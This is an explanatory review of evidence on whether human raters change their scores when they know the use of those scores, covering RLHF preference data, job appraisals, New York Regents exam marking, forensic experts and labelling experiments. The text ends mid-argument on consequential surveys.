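# Do Raters Answer Differently When They Know How Their Ratings Will Be Used? Evidence from Human Feedback and Evaluation

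## How knowing the use of a rating can change it

Raters often know or guess how their answers will be used, and that can change the answers. Suppose a rater reads a chatbot's polite but slightly vague explanation of how to contest a parking fine. On Monday, the instructions describe a survey of what people think of chatbots, and she gives the reply 5 out of 7. On Thursday, she is told that the company will use her score to train the model, and she gives the same reply a 3. Her opinion of the reply may not have changed. She may have lowered her score because she thinks a 5 would teach the model to be vague with everyone. Or she may have read more carefully the second time, or guessed that the company was hoping for criticism.

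A rater is someone who scores, labels or compares items for another party's use, also called an "annotator" or "labeller" in machine-learning papers. A rating's downstream use is whatever happens to it afterwards, such as training a model, ranking a news source or deciding a promotion. Label-use awareness is what the rater knows or believes about that use. A mistaken belief counts, since a rater who wrongly thinks that her score matters has the same reasons to adjust it as one who is right.

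Raters often have to guess how their ratings will be used. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, a position paper on disagreement among raters, observe that labelling tasks usually come with very little context. They cite a survey of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, in which more than two-thirds thought that knowing the purpose of a labelling task would help them.

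### From a rating to a model

Survey researchers Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, distinguish annotation, which tends to be objective (is there a bicycle in this picture?), from human feedback, which tends to be subjective (which of these two responses is better?). Feedback has a large effect on how a chatbot behaves. It is usually collected through preference comparisons, in which a rater reads two AI answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people find this much easier than writing an ideal answer.

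From many comparisons the developer fits a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so raters should pick A about 73 times in 100. If the scores are equal, they should pick A 50 times in 100. To fit the scores, the developer starts with the raters' choices and searches for the scores that make those choices most probable. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one. The gap that fits is 0.41. If learning that their ratings will be used for training raises that share to 70%, the gap becomes 0.85, so 10 raters in 100 changing their choice doubles the measured advantage of the cautious answer.

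The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both leaves the probability unchanged. This is why, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level. If a rater becomes kinder to every answer by the same amount, her scores out of 7 will rise but her preference comparisons will stay the same. If she becomes kinder to only one style of answer, both her scores and her comparisons will change.

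The mathematics does not account for why a rater chose as she did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments people make under instructions and time pressure, and contrasts them with the labels in a mathematical dataset. A rater may, for instance, reward a wrong answer for its confident tone.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the fitted reward model then scores the language model's answers in place of the raters. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the language model's earlier behaviour. This step can enlarge the reward model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model may be accurate on average over the comparisons it was fitted to and still overrate certain unusual answers, and that training steers the language model towards those answers. So a modest shift that many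 raters share could be larger in the finished model than in the data, though it may not be.

Human raters are no longer the only source of training signal. Another AI system can compare answers, and an automatic checker can often verify mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues still regard RLHF as necessary for qualities that can't be checked automatically, such as tone or helpfulness. These are also the qualities on which raters have the most room to answer differently when they know how their ratings will be used.

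Ratings are also used to evaluate finished models. In an arena-style evaluation, two models respond to the same prompt, a human or AI judge picks the better response, and the accumulated picks produce a leaderboard. The same formula applies, with models in place of answers. Each vote affects a model's public standing, whether or not anyone also trains on the vote, so a voter with a favourite company has a reason to judge unfairly that a rater in a training project may lack.

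### Six ways an answer can change

The most obvious way that knowing the use of a rating can change it is strategic misreporting, where a rater gives an answer she does not hold in order to influence the decision. For example, a rater who wants chatbots to be more cautious might mark the cautious answer as better, although she found the blunt one more useful. Whether this works depends on her pivotality, which is how much one rater's answer can change the final decision. Pivotality depends in turn on the aggregation rule, the formula that turns many ratings into one score or decision. Suppose five raters hold the scores 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, so the mean is 4.8 and the median is 5. If one of the raters who holds a 4 reports 1 instead, to pull the result towards her own view, the mean falls to 4.2 but the median stays at 5. An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result she prefers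 by misreporting. The median is strategyproof in simple cases like this one, where every rater wants the result to be as close as possible to her own score.

Standard reward learning does not prevent raters from gaining by misreporting their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists incentives for strategic reporting among the known problems of pooling comparisons from people whose preferences differ, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers a proof that existing RLHF methods are open to such manipulation. These results concern what a rater could gain and do not measure how many raters try.

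Leniency means giving work a higher score than it would get if nothing depended on the score. For example, a teacher might pass a borderline essay because the student would lose a university place by failing.

Knowing how ratings will be used can raise or lower a rater's effort. A rater may read each case twice if she hears that her labels will train a medical system, or click through if she suspects that nobody will look at them. Saving effort can bias labels in a particular direction as well as make them noisier. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had people check tables of emissions figures that an AI system had filled in, and found a weak tendency to leave errors unreported to reduce the workload.

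A teaching signal is feedback chosen to influence what a learner does next rather than to judge what the learner just did. Dog owners give one when they praise a dog for sitting only halfway. A rater gives one when she awards full marks to a mediocre answer because it is the first she has seen all day that admits uncertainty.

Knowing how a rating will be used may also change how the rater reads the question. "How good is this answer?" may mean "did I like it?" in a survey and "should the model talk to everyone like this?" in a training project. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater takes as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each rater can be consistent, so asking them twice will not reveal the difference. The same paper draws on decades of survey research to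 argue that people often have no settled opinion on an unfamiliar question and form one on the spot from whatever is salient. If that is right, telling raters how their ratings will be used should influence them most on contested, value-laden items and least where one answer is clearly better.

Finally, raters may react to being watched, or to what the researcher seems to want. An observation cue, meaning anything that reminds people that someone is watching them, can change behaviour regardless of how the data are used. For example, a rater might slow down because the screen mentions that a supervisor reviews sessions. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, collected 19 studies of this kind of reaction, nearly all from health research. Twelve found some statistically significant effect and five clearly found none. The reviewers concluded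 that taking part in research can change behaviour, but that little is known with confidence about when or by how much.

Participants' guesses about what the researcher wants are a related problem. In *Telling what they want to know*, college students explained the causes of mass murder cases on a questionnaire that identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist, and they tailored their explanations to the researcher's presumed interest. In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles, Wyatt and Frank pooled 52 studies that manipulated such cues openly, for instance by telling participants the hypothesis. Answers moved towards the hypothesis by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, but the prediction interval runs from a moderate shift against the hypothesis to a large shift in its favour. In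 *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley and colleagues (2025) told some of their 2,254 online participants the hypothesis and found no effect on how they behaved or judged. Knowing a hypothesis is different from knowing how a rating will be used, so neither result transfers directly, but they do make it unsafe to assume an effect, or its direction, before measuring it.

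Of the six, only strategic misreporting is dishonest by definition. Leniency can be honest or dishonest: an examiner who rounds up because she cannot decide between a pass and a fail is being honest, but one who passes an essay she knows should fail is not. Low effort is carelessness, unless the rater enters answers she knows are false to finish sooner, which survey researchers call motivated misreporting. A rater who sends a teaching signal means well, and her rating causes problems only when a developer treats it as a judgment of quality. A rater who reads the question differently is truthfully answering a question other than the one the developer intended, and one who slows down under observation may be judging better than she usually does.

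### Measuring the change

The Monday and Thursday scores would make a poor experiment because the rater may remember the reply, be tired, or have used a better chatbot in between. The usual remedy is to randomly assign raters to an informed group, which is told how the ratings will be used, or a control group, which is not, and to give both groups the same items.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, supply a way to see why this works. They write a label as the item's true value plus an error, and split the error into three parts:

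$$\text{label} = \text{true value} + \text{item difficulty} + \text{rater tendency} + \text{passing noise}$$

A rating reflects the item's true value and difficulty, the rater's lasting traits, such as expertise or strictness, and passing noise, such as fatigue. If an experiment tells only one group how its labels will be used, that group's ratings also include the effect of the notice. When the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's, the true values and difficulties cancel because both groups rate the same items. Random assignment spreads strict and generous raters across both groups, so their tendencies roughly cancel too, and passing noise shrinks as the number of labels grows. The remaining difference is the effect of the notice. This effect can look too small if control raters guess how their labels will be used or if informed raters do not believe the notice.

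The control group has to see the same screens and wording in every other respect, because wording and layout change labels on their own. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) showed this for layout in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 raters to five layouts of one task, which was to mark 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All five groups had the same definitions. One layout put both judgments on a single screen. Two layouts showed each tweet on two consecutive screens, one for each judgment, and the other two had raters finish one judgment for all their tweets before starting the other. Within each of these pairs, only the order of the two judgments differed. The share of tweets marked offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%, and the share marked as hate speech from 26.8% to 33.5%. Small language models trained on the five sets of labels also differed in their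 predictions. A researcher who compared last year's survey ratings with this year's training ratings, collected on a redesigned form, could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of knowing how the ratings will be used.

A clean difference between the groups does not show which group is closer to the truth. To determine that, the researcher needs an outside standard, such as an answer key or the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. Tasks that are purely a matter of taste may have no such standard, and Chew and colleagues allow for tasks in which each rater has her own true value. In those cases, an experiment can show that answers changed but not that they got worse.

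When there is a standard to judge ratings against, researchers can measure discernment and polarisation as well as the average rating. Discernment is the gap between the average rating of good items and the average rating of bad items. Polarisation is the gap between the average ratings that two opposed groups give to the same item. In the invented example below, two political groups of equal size, X and Y, rate how far they trust a reliable and an unreliable news site, from 1 to 7. The first row shows the control group, and the other rows show three ways an informed group might answer.

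| Raters | Reliable site, X | Reliable site, Y | Unreliable site, X | Unreliable site, Y | Average | Discernment | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Informed, more generous | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Informed, more careful | 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Informed, more partisan | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

In each informed row, one measure changes and the other two stay the same. A researcher who looked only at the average would notice the generous raters but miss the partisan raters and the careful raters, whose answers improved.

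Whether the partisan answers do harm depends on the aggregation rule and on who is rating. All four partisan scores differ from the control scores, but when the two groups are equal in size, the reliable site still averages 5 and the unreliable one 3, so a platform that ranks the sites by their mean gets the same ranking. If group Y outnumbers group X by three to one, the control raters still put the reliable site ahead, by 4.5 to 3.5, while the partisan raters produce a tie at 4. The generous raters leave the ranking intact in both cases. They can still do harm if the platform promotes every site that averages above 3.5, because with equal groups their extra point lifts the unreliable site from 3 to 4.

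## Job appraisals, exam marks and forensic scores

In 1951, Taylor and Wherry predicted that supervisors would give higher appraisals "for keeps", when pay or promotion was at stake, than they would for research. Teachers who mark exams and psychologists who assess offenders also know that someone's future may depend on their scores. But raters in these professions usually have a tie to the person or the client as well. The supervisor has to work with the employee afterwards, the teacher may know the student, and one side in the court case is paying the psychologist. So when scores change, one also has to ask whether raters changed them because of what the scores would decide or because of these ties.

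### Appraisals for pay and promotion

By the 1990s, about half of the studies testing Taylor and Wherry's prediction had supported it. Jawahar and Williams (1997), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, pooled 22 experiments with a total sample of 57,775. In each experiment, researchers told some raters that their appraisals would decide something, such as pay, promotion or tenure, and told others that the appraisals were for research, feedback or staff development.

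Appraisals that affected decisions such as pay averaged 0.25 standard deviations higher than those collected for research (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38). If a company rates its staff from 1 to 5 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, that is a difference of 0.2 points, the same as raising one employee in five by a full grade. When pay is at stake, work that would earn an average rating in a research study would be rated higher than about 60% of the research ratings.

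Jawahar and Williams give more prominence to a larger figure, about a third of a standard deviation, which includes a correction for noise. Two managers often disagree about the same employee. Their disagreement widens the spread of the scores, so any shift looks smaller when measured against that spread. The correction divides the observed effect by the square root of the ratings' reliability, for which they borrowed a value of 0.60 from earlier work:

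$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.60}} \approx 0.32$$

A personnel department would see the 0.25 in its own files. The 0.32 is an estimate of what it would see if ratings contained no noise.

Either average hides a lot of variation. Jawahar and Williams estimate that the true effect lies anywhere between −0.46 and 1.11 in 95% of settings, so in some workplaces appraisals for pay are probably harsher than appraisals for research. They mention managers who mark down a rebellious subordinate despite good work. Chance differences between samples explain only 2% of the variation, so they looked for conditions under which the effect grew or shrank. These are the clearest ones, with the corrected effect in standard deviations:

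| Condition | Studies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real workplaces and classrooms | 16 | 0.41 |
| Laboratories | 6 | 0.09 |
| Raters from organisations, such as managers | 8 | 0.50 |
| Student raters | 14 | 0.22 |
| Rating someone below the rater | 11 | 0.40 |
| Rating someone above the rater | 8 | 0.09 |

All three contrasts are statistically significant only when tested for a difference in the predicted direction alone, and Jawahar and Williams call most of them tentative. A further contrast, between raters who had observed the person directly (an effect of 0.41) and raters who had watched a videotape (−0.04), adds no new evidence, because the direct-observation studies are almost certainly the same 16 as the field studies. The two sets match in number, total sample (56,714) and result. Jawahar and Williams also had to drop studies that reported too little data to calculate an effect, and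 at least one of these, by McIntyre and colleagues, had not supported the prediction.

Still, the pattern is hard to explain if knowing how a rating will be used is enough to raise it. In a 1976 study by Centra, students heard that a teacher's tenure, salary and promotion would depend on their ratings, but Jawahar and Williams list it among the studies that did not support the prediction of higher ratings. The managers also knew how their ratings would be used, but they had to go on working with the people they rated. A manager may inflate a score to avoid an unpleasant conversation, encourage loyalty or motivate a poor performer, while students have much less reason to do so for a lecturer.

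A manager's rating also has far more influence on the outcome than a student's, because it may be the only one, while a university averages ratings from many students. Confidentiality differs too, since research ratings are usually confidential. A manager who expects the employee to read the score has a reason to be kind even if no money depends on it. Judging by its title, the largest study in the pool, of 34,504 naval appraisals, was about the effects of confidentiality. Jawahar and Williams kept it from dominating by giving every study equal weight. When they weighted the studies by size instead, the average effect was 0.40, and it fell to 0.31 without the naval study.

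So the managers' figure of 0.50 reflects other factors besides knowing how the ratings would be used. A rater who scores chatbot answers for a company has no subordinate to face afterwards, and her score is one of thousands, so the managers' figure is a poor guide to how much knowing the use of her scores would change them.

### Marks just above the pass line

Teachers who marked the Regents, New York State's high-school exit exams, knew exactly what score a student needed. The exams were scored from 0 to 100, and students needed 65 in each of five core subjects for a standard diploma. For some years, 55 was enough for a lesser one. Teachers at the student's own school marked the papers, including the essays, though not necessarily the student's own teacher. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined 1.63 million core exams from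 New York City between 2004 and 2010.

No record shows which marks teachers altered. Dee and colleagues worked it out from the overall distribution of scores, in four steps:

1. Count how many exams received each score.
2. Set aside the scores around the pass mark. For the 65 cutoff, these are the scores from 60 to 64, plus the passing scores that a paper in that range could reach with one more point on an open question.
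3. Fit a smooth curve to all the other scores, and use it to predict how many exams should have received each of the scores set aside.
4. Compare the prediction with the real counts. If teachers lift papers that narrowly fail, exams will be missing below 65, and about the same number of extra exams will appear at or just above it.

For example, suppose the curve predicts 100 exams at each score from 60 to 65, but the real counts are 60 at each score from 60 to 64 and 300 at the pass mark of 65. Then there are 200 fewer exams than predicted just below the pass mark and 200 more at it. Teachers lifted 200 of the 500 exams that should have narrowly failed, or 40%.

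Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers raised 43.9% of the exams that would have fallen just short of a cutoff, or 5.7% of all core exams. The rate was about 24% at schools near the bottom of the range and 56% at schools near the top, and no sizeable group of schools had a rate close to zero.

Students could not have produced the pile-up by aiming for 65, because only the markers had the chart that converts raw points into final scores. High stakes alone don't produce a pile-up either. New York City's younger pupils also sit tests with important cutoffs, but the state marks those tests centrally, and the scores show no pile-up at the cutoffs.

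Schools had to mark maths and science papers a second time if they scored between 60 and 64, but correcting mistakes is unlikely to explain the gap in scores just below 65, because honest corrections would lower scores as well as raise them and would not stop at 65. On the English exam, one extra essay point usually adds four points to the final score, so a 61 becomes a 65 but a 60 becomes only a 64. If teachers were correcting mistakes, papers that started at 60 would partly refill the gap at 64. That gap was, if anything, slightly deeper than the gap from 61 to 63, which makes sense if teachers left papers at 60 alone because one extra essay point would not have been enough for a pass.

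Some of this leniency may have come from honest doubt about borderline essays. But a smaller pile-up appeared even on a 2001 chemistry exam made up entirely of multiple-choice questions, where there is little room for doubt about which answer a student chose. At least some of the altered marks were therefore probably strategic misreporting.

The method detects only abrupt changes at the cutoff. If a teacher gave every student two extra points, the curve would shift along with the counts and the method would miss the leniency. The 43.9% figure therefore measures only the leniency prompted by the pass mark, which is closer to the effect of knowing how a score will be used.

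The marking rules then changed twice. In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an exposé of the practice. That May the state banned schools from re-marking papers once they knew the score. In June 2012, about half of the city's high schools joined a pilot scheme in which teachers from other schools marked many of the core exams at central sites, and by June 2013 every school had done so. The table shows the share of narrowly failing exams that teachers raised over the 65 mark:

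| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010: re-marking allowed | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011: re-marking banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012: central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4%, indistinguishable from zero | 12.3% |
| 2013: central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The 2012 exams come closest to separating the effect of knowing the pass mark from the effect of a teacher's tie to the school. The pass mark that June was 65 for every school, and it was publicly known. Teachers who marked their own school's papers still raised some of them to a pass, but teachers who marked other schools' papers did not. Knowing the pass mark was necessary, since nobody would raise marks to 65 without knowing that 65 mattered, but it does not seem to have been sufficient.

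The 2011 ban complicates this conclusion. It removed most of the manipulation even though the same teachers still marked the same school's students against the same pass mark. Teachers could no longer return to a paper after adding up the score. Before the ban, a teacher could see that a student needed two more points and then look for them. Afterwards, she had to mark each answer without being certain that it would decide whether the student passed. The newspaper stories probably made teachers more careful as well. But the size of the drop suggests that it matters a great deal whether raters know that a particular score is pivotal, and not only whether they know what scores are for in general. Central marking may also have hidden the near misses, in which case it removed some of that knowledge along with the tie.

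Dee and colleagues tested several selfish motives for the manipulation and found little support for any of them. Manipulation was more common before federal and city accountability systems began to judge schools on these exams (60.0% of near misses) than afterwards (42.4%), the opposite of what we would expect if teachers were protecting their school from official sanctions. Schools that had missed their federal targets altered about as many marks as schools that had met them. In an experiment that randomly offered some schools bonuses of up to $3,000 per union member for good results, the rate was 41.3% in the schools that could earn a bonus and 44.2% in the others. Teachers also raised 37.3% of the near misses at 65 on optional exams such as physics, so they were not only helping students who would otherwise leave without a diploma.

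The remaining explanation is that teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of barely failing, which Dee and colleagues call altruism. This is partly an argument by elimination, because the data do not identify who marked each paper, but it has some direct support. Within the same school, students with poor behaviour records were less likely to have a near miss raised, so teachers seem to have drawn on what they knew about the student. The habit also belonged to particular groups of teachers. A subject's rate of altered marks tended to persist over the years when the same staff stayed, but the old rate barely predicted the new one when the staff had completely changed.

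### Experts hired by one side

A forensic psychologist usually has no history with the offender she assesses, but she is working for one side of the case. In American cases over whether to confine a sexual offender as a "sexually violent predator", the state and the defence may each bring an expert. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) cites an earlier finding that the state's experts reported much higher scores than defence experts on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a 40-point measure of psychopathic traits. Lawyers could have caused that gap by their choice of experts, without influencing anyone's scoring. *Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, explains that lawyers deliberately look for experts they have reason to think will support their side.

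In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues assigned experts to a side at random, so that lawyers could not choose them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered 118 experienced psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on the tests used in these cases. In return, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of offenders' files. When they came back some weeks later, each met a real attorney who appeared to represent either the prosecution or the defence. The meeting lasted about 15 minutes, according to Big Think. Palo Alto University reports that 108 experts then scored the files, not knowing that everyone had the same four.

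The experts used two instruments. With the PCL-R, the assessor judges traits such as glibness or lack of remorse from interviews and records. The Static-99R estimates the risk of another sexual offence mostly from facts such as the offender's age and previous convictions. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that in three of the four cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher than defence experts did. Individual experts often disagreed by more, with a six-point gap in nearly a third of the pairs of one prosecution and one defence expert. The two sides differed less on the Static-99R.

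Palo Alto University attributes this to the amount of judgment each instrument requires. An evaluator can favour a client more easily when deciding whether a man feels remorse than when counting his convictions. The appraisal experiments provide weak evidence of a similar pattern. Jawahar and Williams found an effect of 0.34 on ordinary rating scales and 0.18 on forced-choice forms, which psychologists designed to make deliberate inflation harder. On scales that tie each grade to a described behaviour, the effect was 0.03. Only a few studies used the stricter formats, and the differences were not statistically significant.

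A stricter instrument can also shift bias from the score to how it is reported. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* compares how evaluators for each side prefer to present a score. Defence evaluators were more likely to favour reporting the chance of reoffending within 5 years, with a statement of the uncertainty, while prosecution evaluators were more likely to favour the 10-year figure, calculated from a high-risk group of offenders. Both figures may be accurate, but a jury would hear different levels of danger for the same man. The evaluators were not randomly assigned to sides, so part of the difference may come from whom the lawyers chose to hire.

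Both groups of experts in Murrie's experiment believed that their scores would matter in the same kind of legal case, and only the side that had hired them differed. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a tie to the client, but it can't show how experts would score if they thought that nothing depended on the result. A fee and a short meeting were enough to produce the effect. The experts did know something about how their scores would be used, because they knew which side would use them, but this differs from what the teachers knew. The teachers responded to what a mark would do to a student, while the experts moved towards the answer that would suit whoever had hired them.

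The experts may not have noticed their bias. Murrie told PBS that he considers it unconscious, and *Pacific Standard* reports that experts tended to think they were unaffected even after the researchers sent them the scores for comparison. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that the bias could arise because an expert comes to feel part of a team, or because she gives more weight to evidence that fits her client's position and overlooks the rest. In either case she would believe the score she gave, so she would not be misreporting strategically. Not every expert in the experiment showed the bias.

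### Whether the low-stakes score is the true one

A score given when less is at stake is not necessarily more accurate. A manager who fills in a form for a research project has less reason to flatter anyone, but may also have less reason to think carefully. Jawahar and Williams come close to treating the lower-stakes score as the true one when they call appraisals for pay artificially high and advise personnel researchers to avoid them, but they measured how high the appraisals were, not how accurate.

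One way to check which kind of appraisal is more accurate is to see which agrees better with another measure of ability. If job interviews pick out good workers, interview results should correlate more strongly with the more accurate appraisals. Jawahar and Williams report mixed evidence from earlier reviews. Interview results had a correlation of 0.47 with research appraisals and 0.36 with appraisals for administrative use, which favours the research appraisals. But for unstructured interviews the order reversed slightly, to 0.38 and 0.41. For two tests of mental ability it reversed sharply, to 0.57 and 0.83, although the reviewers attributed this to the small number of people behind the 0.83. These figures also come from different studies of different workers. Nobody had the same managers appraise the same staff for both purposes and then checked which appraisals were right.

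Higher appraisals may do little harm if everyone's scores rise equally, because the ranking stays the same. They do harm when some managers are more generous than others, or when managers rate so many people near the top of the scale that good and excellent workers get the same score. Jawahar and Williams suspect that this bunching happens, but comparing averages cannot show it.

The forensic experiment has a related gap because it compared prosecution experts only with defence experts, not with experts who had no client. It shows that the two sides cannot both be right about the same file, but not whether one side scored too high, the other too low, or both. Averaging their scores would give an accurate result only if the two sides erred by equal amounts in opposite directions.

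The Regents exams have a better standard, since the smooth curve approximates how many papers would have passed under ordinary marking. Even here, a wrong mark was not always bad for the student. Dee and colleagues compared students who scored near the pass mark before and after the reforms, using higher-scoring students to account for other changes over time. Having a mark raised increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but lowered the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, though the second estimate is much less precise. Some students who failed after the reforms studied the material again, retook the exam and went on to harder courses. Others never passed, and left school without the diploma they would have received under lenient marking.

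## Effort and care when labels count and when they do not

Unlike the managers, teachers and hired experts, a worker who marks cells in a microscope image usually has nobody to favour. She has never met the patient and has no stake in where the cells are. If she labels differently once she knows what the labels are for, the most likely reason is that she is putting in more or less effort.

### Labels that nobody will keep

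Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, posted an image-labelling job on Mechanical Turk and hired 2,471 workers, a little over half of them in the United States and the rest in India. The job looked like any other on the site, and the workers did not know they were in an experiment. They had to click as close as possible to the centre of every cell in an image. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the next and so on down to 2 cents, and could stop after any image.

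Chandler and Kapelner gave all workers the same task and pay but randomly varied what they told them about the work. Some workers watched a video that thanked them, explained that researchers had more medical images than they could label, and called the cells "cancerous tumor cells". Control workers watched a video that gave no purpose and called the cells "objects of interest". A third group watched the control video and saw a warning that nobody would record their labels. These workers could leave at that point, and those who stayed had to acknowledge the warning again before they started.

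| What workers heard | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked within two pixels of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels help cancer researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| Nothing about the purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| Nobody will keep the labels | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

The values in every column fall from top to bottom, but not all of the differences are statistically reliable. Chandler and Kapelner compared each group with the control workers, adjusting for country. Telling workers the purpose raised the share who took part by 4.6 percentage points. The warning lowered it by 4.0 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

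Telling workers the purpose of the task raised the share who labelled five or more images by 8.5 percentage points, a relative increase of nearly a quarter. Workers who expected their labels to be discarded labelled about as many images as the control workers.

The warning lowered accuracy, measured as the share of cells that workers marked precisely, by 7.2 percentage points, while hearing the purpose raised it by a negligible 0.7. (There was a hint of a gain from hearing the purpose among American workers, and none among Indian workers.) The 7.2-point drop gives every image equal weight. The gap is only 3.7 points in the table, which gives every worker equal weight, so the carelessness was probably worst among people who labeled many images. That fits this pay scheme, since workers who expect their labels to be worthless can click faster and still collect a few cents for each image.

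The warning that the labels would have no use also implied that nobody would check them. Employers on Mechanical Turk can normally penalise bad work, and Chandler and Kapelner suggest that the warning left workers with no incentive to be careful. The experiment can't show whether the warned workers were less accurate because their work had no purpose or because nobody would check it. There is weak evidence that checking mattered more. At the end, workers rated how meaningful the task had been, from 1 to 5. Those who knew the purpose gave it 4.37 on average, the control workers 3.54 and the warned workers 3.44. The warned workers therefore found the task almost as meaningful as the control workers did, although they were clearly less accurate. This evidence is weak because only people who had stayed to the end answered the question.

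The experiment may also understate both effects. More people left after the warning, and Chandler and Kapelner presume that those who left would have been the most careless. Some control workers guessed the purpose anyway. One wrote that assuming the "objects" were cells had made the job "kind of interesting".

The result is a little disappointing for a company that buys labels, because a good cause attracted more workers and kept them longer but did not make their labels detectably better.

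### Mammograms with no patient waiting

Radiologists have far more training than casual online workers, and far more depends on their work. In a screening clinic, a woman may die if a radiologist overlooks her cancer, and a radiologist who recalls a healthy woman puts her through needless tests. If the same radiologist later reads the same mammogram for a research study, the reading won't affect the woman, because she has already had her result.

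In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists read old mammograms, some that they had personally read in the clinic and others from a common set that none of them had seen there. Both sets contained more cancers than ordinary screening would. The study compared each radiologist's decisions about whom to recall with the original decisions from the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and their performance varied less from one radiologist to another there (p < 0.01). These p-values indicate that chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences, but they don't measure how large the differences were.

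Less care in the laboratory would explain why radiologists did worse there than in the clinic, but having less information might also explain it. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that in some earlier comparisons of this kind, radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis, or extra ultrasound and magnified images, in the clinic but not in the test.

Soh and colleagues tried to remove that difference. Ten expert readers from the public screening programme in New South Wales each reread 200 examinations they had reported in the clinic in the previous five years. In the test conditions closest to clinical work, they could also see the woman's earlier mammograms. Their ratings agreed with their original reports at about 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. To see how much of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency, Soh and colleagues had five other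 readers rate one set twice under identical conditions, and their two rounds agreed at only 0.77. On this evidence, moving from the clinic to a test changed the readers' decisions very little.

Overall accuracy, if anything, went up in the test. Three of the ten readers improved significantly in at least one test condition, and none got significantly worse. But the choice of cases may have produced some of this gain. Soh and colleagues aimed to give each reader ten cancers that she had caught in the clinic and ten that she had missed, so her clinic score was about 50% by design. The five other readers who tried one of these sets typically caught 70% of its cancers. A reader could therefore beat her clinic score without being any more careful, just by looking again at cancers she had missed.

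A radiologist who knows that someone will mark her test answers may also concentrate to protect her reputation, even though no patient depends on her. The two mammography studies therefore leave the direction of the effect open, and it may well differ between a relaxed research session and one that feels like an exam.

Whether radiologists take more or less care in a study than in the clinic matters for medical AI because developers often test a tool in a reader study, in which radiologists interpret a set of old cases with and without it. Suppose radiologists catch 80 of 100 cancers in the clinic but only 72 in the study, because they know nobody's health is at stake. With the tool, they catch 80 in the study. The study shows a gain of eight cancers, but the tool may only have made up for the missing care, and it might add nothing in the clinic. If radiologists instead try harder in the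 study than at work, the study could hide a real benefit. The comparison would still be fair if reduced care lowered the scores with and without the tool by the same amount, but that is unlikely because a large part of the tool's purpose is to catch what an inattentive reader misses.

If radiologists differ more from one another in the laboratory than in the clinic, a developer needs more of them to detect the same gain. A tool that makes them more consistent in a study may also be reducing disagreement that is much smaller in the clinic.

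### When a survey answer can change a policy

Besides looking carefully, raters have to report what they think. Economists have worked out when a rater who expects her answer to count has a reason to be truthful.

The problem comes from surveys that ask people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as the protection of an endangered species. Sceptics object that respondents can say yes to an imaginary bill without paying anything. Carson and Groves (2007) replied that the bill can be imaginary as long as the survey is consequential, meaning that respondents care about the outcome and think their answers might influence what an agency does. *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) turned this argument into a short proof for a yes-or-no vote.

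Suppose a government asks residents whether it should plant a row of trees and charge each of them $25. One resident thinks the trees would be worth $40 to her. Her yes vote raises the chance of planting by a small amount, say one percentage point. What she can expect to gain by voting yes instead of no is:

$$\text{gain} = \text{rise in the chance of planting} \times (\text{value to her} - \text{cost to her})$$

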